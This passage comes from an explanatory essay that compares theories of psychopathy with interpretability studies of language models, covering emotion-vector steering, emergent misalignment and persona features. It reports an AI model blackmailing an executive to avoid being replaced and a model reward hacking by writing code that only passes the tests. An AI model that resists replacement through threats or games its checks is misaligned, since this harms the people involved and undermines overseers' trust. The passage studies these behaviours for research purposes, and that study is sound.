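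A second test can make an alarm far more convincing, but only if its errors are independent of the first test's. Suppose developers apply another detector with the same error rates to the 2,055 alarms in the worked example. It would flag about 32 of the 57 real cases and 40 of the 1,998 false ones, raising the share of correct alarms from 3 to 45 percent. However, about 68 of the 100 real cases would go undetected if both detectors had to flag a case.

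Independent tests of people are hard to arrange. A second scan may repeat the errors of the first, and nobody can rerun a man's release to see how often he reoffends. A second expert may not help much either. The two psychiatrists in Barefoot's case agreed, but both testified for the prosecution and neither had examined him.

With a model, developers can repeat the task many times, reword it or remove the pressure. They can also easily run a second probe, but if both probes have learned to detect obedience to instructions, they will make the same mistakes. A record of the agent's actions is better because it does not depend on activations. In the return label case, the record showed that the agent had written the file itself.

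## Whether theories of psychopathy predict what steering does to a model

A deception probe can detect a lie without showing why the model told it. Three of the best-known psychological theories of why people with psychopathy harm others are that they lack fear, that they don't react to other people's distress, and that they can't take in information unrelated to their current goal. We can turn these theories into predictions about models, because researchers can steer a model by weakening or strengthening a representation, then count how often it misbehaves. Anthropic ran experiments of this kind in 2026, although not to test theories of psychopathy.

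### Too little fear

The American psychologist David Lykken proposed that people with psychopathy are born with less capacity for fear than others. Children normally learn to avoid forbidden acts partly because they fear punishment. A child with little fear would learn less from punishment, especially when the forbidden act brings a reward. *Psychopathic personality traits are associated with experimentally induced approach and appraisal* (Schneider, Hofmann and Mokros, 2025) describes how Lykken first tested the idea. He sounded a buzzer before giving people electric shocks and measured how much they sweated while they waited. People with psychopathy sweated less than others.

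*What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* (Marsh, 2013) reviews later evidence that people with psychopathy also frown and startle less when they expect something unpleasant. When Marsh and colleagues asked adolescents to recall frightening events, those with psychopathic traits described fewer bodily symptoms, although judges considered the events just as frightening. Two of these adolescents said they had never felt fear. In *Deficient fear conditioning in psychopathy* (2013), offenders with the highest PCL-R scores had the weakest skin responses to a signal they should have learned to fear, and the link was strongest for the items on emotion and remorse.

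Psychologists often distinguish primary psychopathy, in which people are callous and rarely anxious, from secondary psychopathy, in which antisocial behavior accompanies high anxiety. If Lykken is right, people with primary psychopathy should be the ones who fail to learn fear. In *Psychopaths Show Enhanced Amygdala Activation during Fear Conditioning* (2016), however, people with primary psychopathy learned it normally, while those with secondary psychopathy did not. Both groups had larger amygdala responses than the controls.

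Low fear is also not enough to make someone a psychopath. *The risks of unconcern* (2024) points out that some law-abiding people are just as insensitive to threat. Marsh lists seven signs of impaired fear that people with psychopathy share with patients who have amygdala damage, and treats the overlap as evidence that the amygdala produces fear. But SM, the patient without a working amygdala, is not callous, so psychopathy must require something more.

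### No reaction to distress

In James Blair's theory, signs of distress in a victim, such as a frightened face, normally make an attacker stop. Blair called this the violence inhibition mechanism. As children come to associate hurting people with distress, the thought of doing it becomes unpleasant. Someone who does not react to distress never acquires this aversion, and can hurt people calmly to get what they want.

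The best evidence comes from studies of how well people recognize emotions. Marsh cites two meta-analyses in which people with psychopathy were worse than others at recognizing fear in faces, bodies and voices, but not at recognizing anger. The results for sadness were weaker and less consistent. This fits the theory poorly, because a sad or crying victim is clearly distressed.

*Facial responsiveness of psychopaths to the emotional expressions of others* (2018) provides contrary evidence. The researchers measured activity in the muscle that draws the eyebrows together while people looked at angry, happy and sad faces. Offenders high in psychopathy responded as strongly as other offenders and non-offenders. This suggested to the researchers that people with psychopathy may register what others feel and still disregard it. But the paper did not report responses to fearful faces, for which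 the evidence of a deficit is strongest.

Another objection is that people with psychopathy may be capable of the emotional responses they seem to lack. In *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* (2018), people with psychopathy showed a wide range of emotional responses when researchers asked them to try. The researchers do not claim that these people respond that way in daily life, only that theories should distinguish between being unable to respond and not responding.

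### Attention fixed on a goal

Joseph Newman's response modulation hypothesis could explain that distinction. Smith and Lilienfeld (2015), in *The Response Modulation Hypothesis of Psychopathy*, describe the proposed deficit as difficulty adjusting behavior once a dominant response is under way. A psychopathic robber intent on the cash register would miss the clerk's terror, but might react to it normally if something drew his attention to it. The deficit should therefore depend on the situation, as *Fearful Faces do Not Lead to Faster Attentional Deployment* (2017) notes, and should affect neutral as well as emotional information.

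Newman and his colleagues tested this by measuring how hard people blink at a sudden noise. People normally blink harder when they expect a shock. In a group of 125 prisoners, those with psychopathy showed a normal increase when their task was to attend to the warning of a shock, but a much smaller one when they had to attend to something else. *Specifying the Attentional Selection That Moderates the Fearlessness of Psychopathic Offenders* (2011) reported that, in 87 other prisoners, the deficit appeared only if the prisoners had already focused on something else when the warning came. Lykken's theory does not easily explain why the same people would be fearless in one condition and normal in the others.

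The main objection is that the effect is fairly small. Smith and Lilienfeld pooled the available studies and found an average correlation of 0.20 between psychopathy and problems with response modulation, which means the two share 4 percent of their variation. Defenders of the theory consider this good support and dispute parts of the analysis. The evidence is also inconsistent. *A reduction in the pupil's response to affective sounds in psychopathy* (2022) describes an experiment in which changing what people paid attention to did not reveal any effect of psychopathy on their reactions to unpleasant images.

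Each theory may be right about some people. *Emotional Processing in Incarcerated Men and Women* (2026) suggests that emotional problems in psychopathy can arise through several processes rather than a single deficit.

### Missing restraint or an added motive

All three theories describe missing restraint, but a person without fear still needs a motive to commit a crime. Marsh reports that people with psychopathy have normal or stronger than usual feelings of anger and of excitement about rewards, and that they are especially likely to become angry when something frustrates their goals. Some brain studies have also found that they have a larger striatum, a region involved in pursuing rewards.

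Schneider and colleagues tested a more unusual motive, the enjoyment of fear. They asked 211 people to approach or avoid pictures on a screen. People with more manipulative and callous traits were somewhat faster to approach frightening pictures and rated them more positively. However, the average rating was 1.8 on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive), so most of these people probably still found the pictures unpleasant, but less so than others did.

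Experiments on models have produced both kinds of change. Removing the refusal direction takes away restraint without giving the model any harmful aim of its own, while adding the toxic persona latent makes it give malicious answers to harmless questions.

It is difficult to tell from a model's conduct whether training has strengthened its motive or weakened its restraint. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever its motive is stronger than its restraint, and that it starts with a motive of 3 and a restraint of 5. If training lowers the restraint to 2 or raises the motive to 6, the model will misbehave in the same way, because the motive exceeds the restraint by 1 in both cases. A researcher could also produce the misconduct by steering the original model to add 3 to its motive. That would show that a stronger motive can cause misconduct, but not that training made other models misaligned by strengthening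 their motive. To find that out, researchers also need to record activations from those models.

The theories make the following predictions about models.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Too little fear | Weakening the representation of fear or nervousness increases misconduct |
| No reaction to distress | Weakening the representation of a victim's distress, or of empathy, increases misconduct |
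| Attention fixed on a goal | The model represents the harm, but this has little effect once it is pursuing a goal, unless something directs it back to the harm |
| Added motive | Strengthening a motive increases misconduct even if restraint is intact |

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for representations of emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories in which a character felt a given emotion, using 171 emotion words such as "happy" and "desperate". The model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every word, or about 205,000 stories.

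They then ran the stories through the model and averaged its activations over each one, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear. The vector for desperation is the average for the desperation stories minus the average across all the emotions. To remove features unrelated to emotion, they also recorded activations on emotionally neutral text, found the main ways these varied, and subtracted those patterns from every vector.

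A vector made this way might respond only to emotional words. The researchers checked this with prompts in which a user reported taking Tylenol for back pain, and they changed only the number of milligrams. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active, so the vectors depend on what the text means.

In another test, the model chose between activities in pairs drawn from a set of 64, and the researchers used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the chess scale, if the model had chosen an activity over another half the time, it would now choose that activity about 77 percent of the time with "blissful"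 steering and 15 percent with "hostile" steering.

The vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that point, including a fictional character's, rather than a lasting mood. They can therefore help explain a particular act, but an active "desperate" vector is not evidence that the model has a desperate or dangerous disposition.

### Blackmail and cheating

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the company's summary of the study, describes how these vectors affected misconduct. In one test, the model played an email assistant at a fictional company. It read emails showing that another AI system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed someone in 22 percent of runs across a set of such scenarios. The released version rarely does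 so.

The "desperate" vector became active when the model read the executive's pleas to a colleague to keep the affair quiet, and again when the model wrote its own response. It peaked as the model reasoned that it had only seven minutes left and decided on blackmail. The researchers then steered the model to test whether the emotion vectors affected its decision.

| Steering | Effect |
|---|---|
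| More "desperate" | More blackmail |
| More "calm" | Less blackmail |
| Less "calm" | Extreme replies, including one presenting the choice as blackmail or death |
| Less "nervous" | More blackmail |
| Moderately more "angry" | More blackmail |
| Much more "angry" | The model exposed the affair to the whole company |

Strong anger was self-defeating, since the model could no longer use the secret as a threat.

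The researchers also gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. In one, it had to write a function that summed a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. It then found that all the test lists shared a mathematical property that allowed a shortcut, and submitted code that passed the tests but would fail on other lists. AI researchers call this reward hacking. The "desperate" vector grew more active after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered cheating, and subsided once the tests passed. Steering with "desperate" increased reward hacking, and steering with "calm" reduced it.

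When the researchers subtracted "calm", the model cheated and its writing was obviously emotional, with outbursts in capital letters. Adding "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the model's written reasoning stayed composed and methodical. Checking the text for signs of agitation would have missed these cases.

### How far the results match the theories

The "nervous" result fits Lykken's theory, since reducing a representation close to fear made the model more willing to do something risky and harmful. The "calm" result does not fit. One psychopathy questionnaire that Marsh describes gives people a higher score for staying calm when others would panic, but steering the model toward calm reduced blackmail. If low fear were the main cause of the model's misconduct, making it calmer should not have made it behave better.

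The "desperate" result fits an added motive better. It resembles reactive aggression, in which a person lashes out in response to a threat or frustration, more than callousness. The effect of strong anger resembles reactive aggression even more closely, because the model damaged its own position. The comparison is imperfect because blackmail is planned and has a goal, and Marsh notes that psychopathic traits predict that kind of aggression particularly well.

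The experiments are less informative about the other two theories. The model represented the executive's desperation before blackmailing him, so it registered his distress. But Blair's theory is about whether distress stops an attacker, and testing that would require steering with a representation of the victim's distress while the model decides what to do. To test Newman's theory, researchers could tell the model about the harm to the executive either before or after it starts trying to avoid replacement, and see whether only the early warning reduces blackmail.

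None of this shows that the model and the human brain share a mechanism. As with the Dark Triad questionnaires, the model could have learned the pattern from human text, in which desperate characters often do things they would otherwise never do and nervous ones hesitate. Lykken's evidence consists largely of bodily reactions, such as sweating and blinking, that the model doesn't have. Sofroniew and colleagues also caution that the mechanisms may be quite different from human ones and that their results don't imply the model feels anything.

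Anthropic nevertheless argues that reasoning about models in human terms is essential for understanding their behavior. The steering results support a limited version of this claim, because several effects went in the direction that ordinary ideas about desperation and calm would predict. But those predictions require no neuroscience. Newman's timing effect would better test whether psychopathy research adds something, because a model is unlikely to have learned from stories that a warning works only if it comes before someone has focused on a goal. Even then, a model could show the same effect for another reason, such as the general effect of word order on its answers.

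### What misaligned fine-tuning suppresses and amplifies

Anthropic's experiments show what steering can do, but not what training changes in a model that becomes misaligned. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues examined those changes in four openly available models. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and another on good advice about the same subject, then compared the two copies using sparse autoencoders. Because both copies had learned to give advice on the same subject, differences between them are more likely to come from the harmful content than from the subject or format.

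Harmful fine-tuning amplified features for manipulation, sarcasm, role-play and attempts to get around a model's restrictions. It also suppressed features for refusal, empathetic language, responding to a crisis and identifying as an assistant. This evidence suggests that the misaligned models had both lost restraint and gained something resembling a motive.

The researchers then steered with 126 features that looked relevant. Amplifying 25 of them in the well-behaved copies produced coherent misaligned answers. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3, raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62 percent, while fine-tuning raised it to at most 35 percent. One of the effective features in Qwen was a "Machiavellian strategist".

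Strengthening features that training had suppressed also reduced misalignment. Among models trained on bad medical advice, strengthening a feature for claims about being an assistant reduced Llama's misalignment rate from 22.9 to 1.7 percent, and strengthening one for polite uncertainty reduced Gemma 2's from 27.5 to 1.3 percent. As in the example with motive and restraint, researchers could correct the behavior either by weakening what training had strengthened or by restoring what it had suppressed.

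This only weakly supports Blair's theory. Vetter and colleagues chose and labeled the features by hand, most of the features that changed had no obvious connection to alignment, and the best examples of restored restraint involve politeness, safety warnings and the assistant's role rather than empathy. The two kinds of change may also be a single change, because a model that stops writing as a helpful assistant and starts writing as a villain would become less empathetic and more manipulative at once. Researchers could test this by amplifying a manipulation feature in a well-behaved model and checking whether its refusal and empathy features weaken without further intervention.

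Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features. They found many stories and fan pages about villains, and texts about domination and control. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that another AI model wrote from them did. The misalignment rate reached up to 10.4 percent in Gemma 3, compared with 4.0 percent when the source documents were random. One possible explanation is that fine-tuning links the assistant role to a villain character the model had already learned.

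### Steering compared with brain stimulation

Steering is more like brain stimulation than a lesion, because it changes activity only until researchers stop it. Doctors can stimulate the brain from outside with magnetic pulses or from inside with implanted electrodes. Both methods give better evidence of cause than a scan does, but the strength of the evidence depends on the dose, the comparison and the side effects.

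Researchers who steer a model know exactly what they have added, while brain stimulation is less predictable. Rapid magnetic pulses usually make the cortex more excitable, but up to 30 percent of people show no change or the opposite effect. Even when researchers know the dose, pushing the "desperate" vector far above any level it reaches without steering may not explain ordinary blackmail. They should compare the steered level with the level in unsteered runs that end in blackmail. They should also test several doses, since a study that used only strong anger steering would have missed the increase in blackmail at moderate strength.

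If an effect is specific to one site, stimulating another site should not produce it. Electrically stimulating a small area at the back of the right fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, distorts how people see faces, while stimulating the same area on the left does not. Vetter and colleagues made a similar comparison by steering three of their models with 50 random features each, drawn from those that fine-tuning had changed most. At the best strength for each feature, random features produced misaligned answers at most 0.2 percent of the time on average, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 percent for the selected features. The selected features' averages are low because most of those features also had no effect.

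Emotion vectors overlap, which makes it harder to show that a steering effect is specific to one emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors, like human ratings of emotions, differ mainly in how pleasant and how intense the emotion is. Subtracting the "nervous" vector may therefore also make the model's state more pleasant or less intense. Researchers could remove the parts of the vector that track pleasantness and intensity, then subtract only the rest. If blackmail still increased, the effect would more likely be specific to nervousness.

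Electrical stimulation and steering both have side effects. An electrode can activate fibers that pass near it, and the activity then spreads to distant regions. Steering affects everything that later layers compute from the altered activations, so a steered model might blackmail someone more often because it has misread the emails. Vetter and colleagues limited this problem by counting only steering strengths at which at most 10 percent of answers were incoherent, but a coherent answer can still rest on a misunderstanding.

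Evidence is most convincing when lesions, stimulation and recordings all support the same conclusion. For example, the area of the fusiform gyrus where stimulation distorts faces also responds to faces in scans, and lesions at sites connected to it can leave people unable to recognize faces. Matching results are less convincing when the methods share a weakness. Researchers have reported that lesions that cause depression and stimulation sites that relieve it belong to the same circuit, but they used the same kind of connection map from healthy people for both, so the criticism of lesion network mapping may also apply here.

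Recording and steering both implicate the "desperate" vector in blackmail. Ablating the vector, the counterpart to a lesion, would test whether the model still blackmailed people in 22 percent of runs without it. If it did, desperation could cause blackmail without being its usual cause. Vetter and colleagues' results show that these kinds of evidence often conflict. The features that fine-tuning changed most were not the ones with the strongest effects when amplified. In Qwen and Gemma 2, the researchers also subtracted the feature that was best at producing misalignment from misaligned models, but this did not consistently remove the misalignment.

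The evidence on psychopathy is even more mixed. Brain scans and lesion studies do not consistently link psychopathy to the amygdala, and ethical limits largely prevent researchers from stimulating the amygdala in prisoners to see whether they become more or less callous.

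## How a network differs from a brain as a thing to search

The most obvious difference between a network and a brain is that researchers can run experiments on a language model that would be unethical or impossible in people. Networks also have no anatomy that stays the same from one model to the next, can write in the voices of many different characters, and learn from human text. Some of these differences make the inferences in earlier sections safer, while others undermine them.

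### Why unit 512 has no counterpart in another model

The amygdala is in the same place in nearly everyone and connects to much the same regions. Neuroscientists depend on this regularity when they line up scans on a standard template, pool coordinates from different studies, or use healthy people's brain connections to interpret a patient's lesion.

Two language models that developers train separately have no such regularity. Each layer's activation vector consists of thousands of numbered units, and training starts from random weights, so it is largely a matter of chance which unit comes to do what. Even the numbering is arbitrary. Suppose unit 1 responds to French and unit 2 to harmful requests, and a later unit calculates

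3 × unit 1 + 5 × unit 2

In a network where unit 2 responds to harmful requests, a later unit might calculate 3 × unit 1 + 5 × unit 2. If a researcher swapped units 1 and 2 along with all the weights attached to them, unit 1 would respond to harmful requests and the later unit would calculate 5 × unit 1 + 3 × unit 2. The result would be the same for every text, so the model would behave exactly as before. Unit 512 in one model may therefore have nothing in common with unit 512 in another.

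Fine-tuned copies of one model are different because they start from the same weights, and fine-tuning usually changes those weights only a little, so unit 512 keeps most of its old role. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, cite evidence that this holds even through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A sparse autoencoder trained on a model's activations before post-training usually still works afterwards.

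But such copies are not independent, so a misalignment direction that several of them share may be a quirk of the original model.

### Superposition

Researchers could ignore the numbering and match units by what they do if each unit represented a single feature, but models represent many more features than they have units. They do this through superposition, in which features share units by occupying overlapping directions. Superposition works because most features are absent from most texts, so unrelated features, such as tax law and penguins, rarely appear together.

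Two units can hold three features if the directions are 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

When only A is present, at strength 1, the activations are (1, 0). Projecting them onto the three directions gives 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. If later layers treat negative scores as zero, they recover the correct strengths. When A and B are both present at strength 1, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the scores are 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and −1 for C. The positive scores still identify which features are present, but at half their true strength. A real layer has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, so this interference is usually much weaker.

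The first unit is part of all three features, which is why deleting single units has the side effects described earlier. A search for one "deception neuron" will therefore probably fail, even if the model has a usable deception direction.

Removing a direction from a model's activations is also different from removing it from the weights. Nadaf prevented misalignment by removing the persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning. Removing it from the weight updates had no effect, with a misalignment rate of 26.6 percent against 26.7 percent in the comparison run. Three attempts to edit the tendency out of the weights after training also failed. A surgeon who removes brain tissue removes both its activity and whatever it had learned, but an intervention on a model can remove one without the other.

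### An atlas without positions

In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to map language models as neuroscientists map the brain, with regions labeled by function. They studied two of Google's Gemma 2 models and one of Meta's Llama models. They ran questions and answers through each model and used sparse autoencoders to record its features. The smallest model had about 426,000 features across 26 layers. They discarded features that were rarely active or active on almost everything, then grouped those that were active on the same examples.

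In the smallest model this produced 270 groups, which the researchers call parcels, a term neuroscientists use for the regions in a brain atlas. Another language model read the texts on which each parcel was most active and gave the parcel a name, such as "Country Identification" or "Legal-Moral Evaluation". Unlike a brain region, a parcel has no position and can include features from many layers.

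Without positions to compare, the researchers had to match parcels across models by their descriptions. For each parcel, a program found the five most similar descriptions in the other model, and a language model picked the closest. Three people then checked 100 matches between the smaller and larger Gemma models. By majority vote, they judged 53 pairs identical in function, 24 partly similar and 21 different, with no majority on the other two.

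That is a much looser correspondence than anatomists find between two people's brains, even though both models belong to the same family. The check included no deliberately mismatched pairs, so we don't know how often people would call two random parcels partly similar. But on new texts, activity corresponded more closely between matched parcels than between randomly paired ones, so the matches are not just similarities in wording.

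A parcel's description can seem right to someone reading the parcel's top examples and still be a poor guide to when the parcel is active. The human judges at least partly approved 56 of 60 descriptions. But when the researchers used the descriptions to predict which parcels would be most active on new examples, the predictions correlated with the real activity at only 0.21 in the larger Gemma model and 0.27 in Llama. The best alternative methods reached 0.15 and 0.17.

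Sun and colleagues also used the parcels to predict brain activity in people listening to stories. The predictions correlated with the real activity at 0.407, compared with 0.367 for a standard method based on model activations. They caution that this does not show that models and brains work in the same way. For example, the label "memory" could cover two different computations, because a person has to store a fact and recall it later, while a model may still have the fact in its input.

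### Which character has the trait

A brain belongs to one person with one history, even if that person behaves differently at work and at home. A language model, however, can write both honest and dishonest characters in the same story. Marks and colleagues explain that it can do this because, to predict the next words of a story, a model has to represent what the characters want and believe. In one of their examples, Linda asks her former colleague David for a reference, not knowing that he wants the same job, and the model continues the story by having David write a lukewarm one.

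According to their persona selection model, a language model learns many such characters from text, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, the character users talk to. They don't claim to have originated the idea. If it is right, a feature for manipulation could become active while the model writes about David even if the Assistant isn't manipulative. As we saw, emotion vectors follow whichever character's emotion is relevant at that point in the text.

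An internal marker of deceit could therefore belong to a story character, to the Assistant or to the network as a whole, and each possibility leads to different expectations.

| The trait belongs to | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| A character in a story | It appears when the model writes that character and disappears when the story ends |
| The Assistant | It appears across unrelated tasks when the model answers as the Assistant, but not necessarily when it writes other characters |
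| The network | It affects the output whichever character the model is writing |

The evidence that assistants draw on characters from text is fairly good. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". OpenAI's o3 sometimes wrote that it had run code on its own MacBook. Researchers have also found features for sycophancy and sarcasm that are active when people in ordinary text show these traits. Strengthening these features makes the Assistant show the traits too.

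The idea also explains why fine-tuning on insecure code causes broad misalignment, but not when the user in the training data explicitly asks for insecure code. Marks and colleagues suggest asking what sort of character would give the answers in the training data. Someone who secretly puts security flaws in code is probably malicious, while someone who does so on request is only following instructions.

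In one of their examples, they began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about being careful not to reveal a secret goal, then let the model continue. It wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Making paperclips is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, and nothing in Claude's training would plausibly have rewarded it. The model had most likely filled in a familiar story, so an evaluator looking for hidden goals who took the answer literally would have wrongly concluded that the model had this one.

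It is less clear whether there is anything behind the characters. Marks and colleagues describe two opposing views. In one, the network is like a shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, that wears the Assistant as a mask for its own reasons. In the other, it is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims. Anthropic's summary, *Persona selection model*, leaves open whether post-training gives models goals beyond producing plausible text. It also raises the possibility that longer post-training will make models less like characters, and notes that post-training already increased substantially in 2025. The essay *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* points out why the answer matters in practice: the effect of a safety technique depends on how much of the model's behavior its persona explains.

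Li and colleagues doubt that personas explain emergent misalignment. Besides giving models the evil instructions described earlier, they showed models eight examples of evil answers before each question. Fine-tuned models behave worst on prompts close to their training data, but the models shown examples tended to behave worse on more distant prompts, with an average correlation of +0.43 between distance and evilness. If all these models had adopted the same evil character, their patterns of behavior should have been more alike.

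Defenders can reply that training could favor more than one character. Bad medical answers, for example, could favor a malicious assistant or a sarcastic one, and these would behave badly in different situations. This is reasonable, but if defenders can add a new character to explain every new pattern, their account may predict nothing. They would have to specify in advance which character a dataset should favor and how that character would answer unfamiliar questions.

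### What full access repairs

Nobody can know how EVR would have behaved at 36 without his operation. With a model, researchers can compare an altered copy with the original, and any ability the copy keeps cannot be the result of years of recovery.

Researchers can also avoid confounded groups more easily with networks than with people. They can train two copies of a model on datasets that differ mainly in whether the advice is harmful, as Vetter and colleagues did, rather than adjusting statistically for prisoners' drug use or upbringing. They can rerun a model on the same input with one change, as Nadaf did by changing only the description of the speaker. This works less well with people, because they remember the first version.

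Researchers rarely lack trials either, since a model can answer the same question thousands of times. But answers to the same question tend to be similar, so Nadaf counts prompts rather than answers when testing for significance.

However, the number of independent models is still small. Suppose an effect is equally likely to go in either direction in any given model. Three models will agree by chance a quarter of the time, even if researchers collect 10,000 answers from each. With six models, chance agreement falls to about 3 percent. Nadaf used one original model, and Sun and colleagues used three from two families. Outside researchers can do this work only on models whose weights are public, which usually do not include the strongest ones.

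A complete recording of a network's activity does not correct poor labels. Sun and colleagues asked three people to label 570 responses that an automatic procedure had already labeled for problems such as false statements, social bias and failure to refuse. The majority label matched the automatic one exactly for 73 percent of the responses. People and the procedure agreed on whether a response was socially biased only 64 percent of the time. Much of the disagreement concerned answers that went against a stereotype, which the procedure counted as unbiased and people often called biased. The researchers' bias detector predicted the automatic labels almost perfectly, with an AUROC of almost exactly 1, but people might not call what it detected bias.

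Easy access can also worsen the problem of flexible analysis. To build their atlas, Sun and colleagues had to decide how active a feature must be to count, how selective it must be, and how many parcels to allow. Some of these thresholds differed between models. They chose the number of parcels using a score in which a language model's assessment of the descriptions counted for 60 percent. They did rebuild the atlas with 16 combinations of two other settings, and the parcels stayed fairly similar.

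### Learning from human writing

A model may have learned a human-like pattern from human writing, so the resemblance is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, as with the Dark Triad questionnaires. But researchers can investigate where a model's traits came from by following its training. Psychiatrists usually meet people with psychopathy after the disposition has formed, and Benjamin and colleagues had to piece together JP's childhood from old records. Developers can save a model at any point in training and later restart from that point with different data. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used such snapshots to find persona vectors very early in pretraining.

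Nadaf calculated how a model's weights would change after the first step of fine-tuning on insecure code, and after the first step on the same kind of code presented as teaching material. For 75 groups of prompts, he then estimated how far each change would shift the model's preference from an aligned answer toward a misaligned one. The estimated shift was larger for the insecure version in 69 percent of the groups, although the average difference was only about 7 percent of the shift common to both. The estimates had correlations of 0.77 to 0.80 with the changes he measured later in training, up to step 375.

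A control experiment counts against interpreting this as a way to predict misalignment before it develops. One step of training on harmless chat pushed the model toward misaligned answers slightly more than a step on insecure code did. As Nadaf acknowledges, the first step mostly predicts how easily the model's answers to a given prompt can be shifted at all. A psychiatrist who followed only future offenders from birth could similarly mistake an ordinary feature of growing up for an early sign of crime.

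Following a model's development also leaves some questions about origins unanswered. Nadaf found the persona subspace in a model that had already been post-trained, so his experiments can't show whether the subspace came from human writing or from post-training.

### Whether to borrow from neuroscience

*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) argues that interpretability researchers are running into problems that neuroscientists have faced for decades. The main problem is that researchers in both fields tend to treat locating a function as explaining it. For example, neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits were involved in processing speech, but they understood what each circuit did only after working out what steps the task might require.

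Vilas and colleagues recommend explaining an ability at four levels: what the model does and why, the steps it follows, the basic operations behind those steps, and the components that carry them out. To name the capital of France, for example, a model might raise the scores of words associated with France and of words associated with capitals, then choose the word with the highest combined score. A similar account of lying might describe how the model retrieves the truth, predicts what the listener will believe, and selects a false statement. A deception probe gives only a clue about where some of these steps happen.

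They also call for severe tests, which a false hypothesis would probably fail. Researchers should ask how likely their method is to reveal that a mechanism is absent. Two such tests are mapping random lesions and extracting a "misalignment direction" from a harmless model. This advice is sound whether or not networks resemble brains.

Skeptics can reply that neuroscience has a mixed record even with brains. Vilas and colleagues themselves quote a critic who said that projects to explain cognition by mapping the brain's wiring in detail "overpromised and underdelivered". One reason is that a circuit rarely corresponds to a single function. Jonas and Kording's experiments on a processor suggest that some of neuroscience's standard methods can mislead even when researchers have complete data. Vilas and colleagues also warn that ideas about how learning and evolution shape brains do not transfer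 easily to models.

Some interpretability researchers prefer to start from the network. In 2023 Chris Olah, a pioneer of this approach, proposed studying models "without a priori theories", by breaking them into small elements and building explanations up from those. Vilas and colleagues respond that researchers always make assumptions, including about what the elements are. Researchers who studied individual neurons assumed that neurons were the right unit, and superposition suggests they often were not.

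Olah also co-wrote the persona selection model, which recommends reasoning about AI assistants in human terms. The recommendation is based on what models have read, so it supports borrowing from psychology more than from neuroscience. Anatomical comparisons are harder to defend. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* calls these vectors "loosely analogous to parts of the brain", which could lead readers to expect a fixed location that is the same in every model. Li and colleagues object to human comparisons more generally because they think researchers would learn more from studying how misbehavior depends on the training data.

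Researchers can test whether a brain-inspired map is worth using by comparing it with simpler tools. Sun and colleagues used their parcels to detect several kinds of bad answers and also reported how well other detectors did.

| Bad answers to detect | Model | AUROC with parcels | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | Gemma 2, smaller | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Social bias | Gemma 2, larger | 0.992 | 0.991 |
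| False answers to factual questions | Llama | 0.691 | 0.673 |
| Answers repeating common misconceptions | Llama | 0.663 | 0.632 |
| Answers swayed by the user's opinion | Llama | 0.642 | 0.675 |
| Failure to refuse harmful requests | Llama | 0.984 | 0.852 |

The parcels had a large advantage only for failures to refuse. In that comparison, the detector used activations from the finished answer, where a refusal is easy to recognize. None of the alternatives was an ordinary probe of the model's activations. For social bias, where one of the alternatives was such a probe, the difference was 0.001. The researchers also did not test the same features in random groups, so the gains could come from the sparse autoencoder rather than from organizing its features like a brain atlas.
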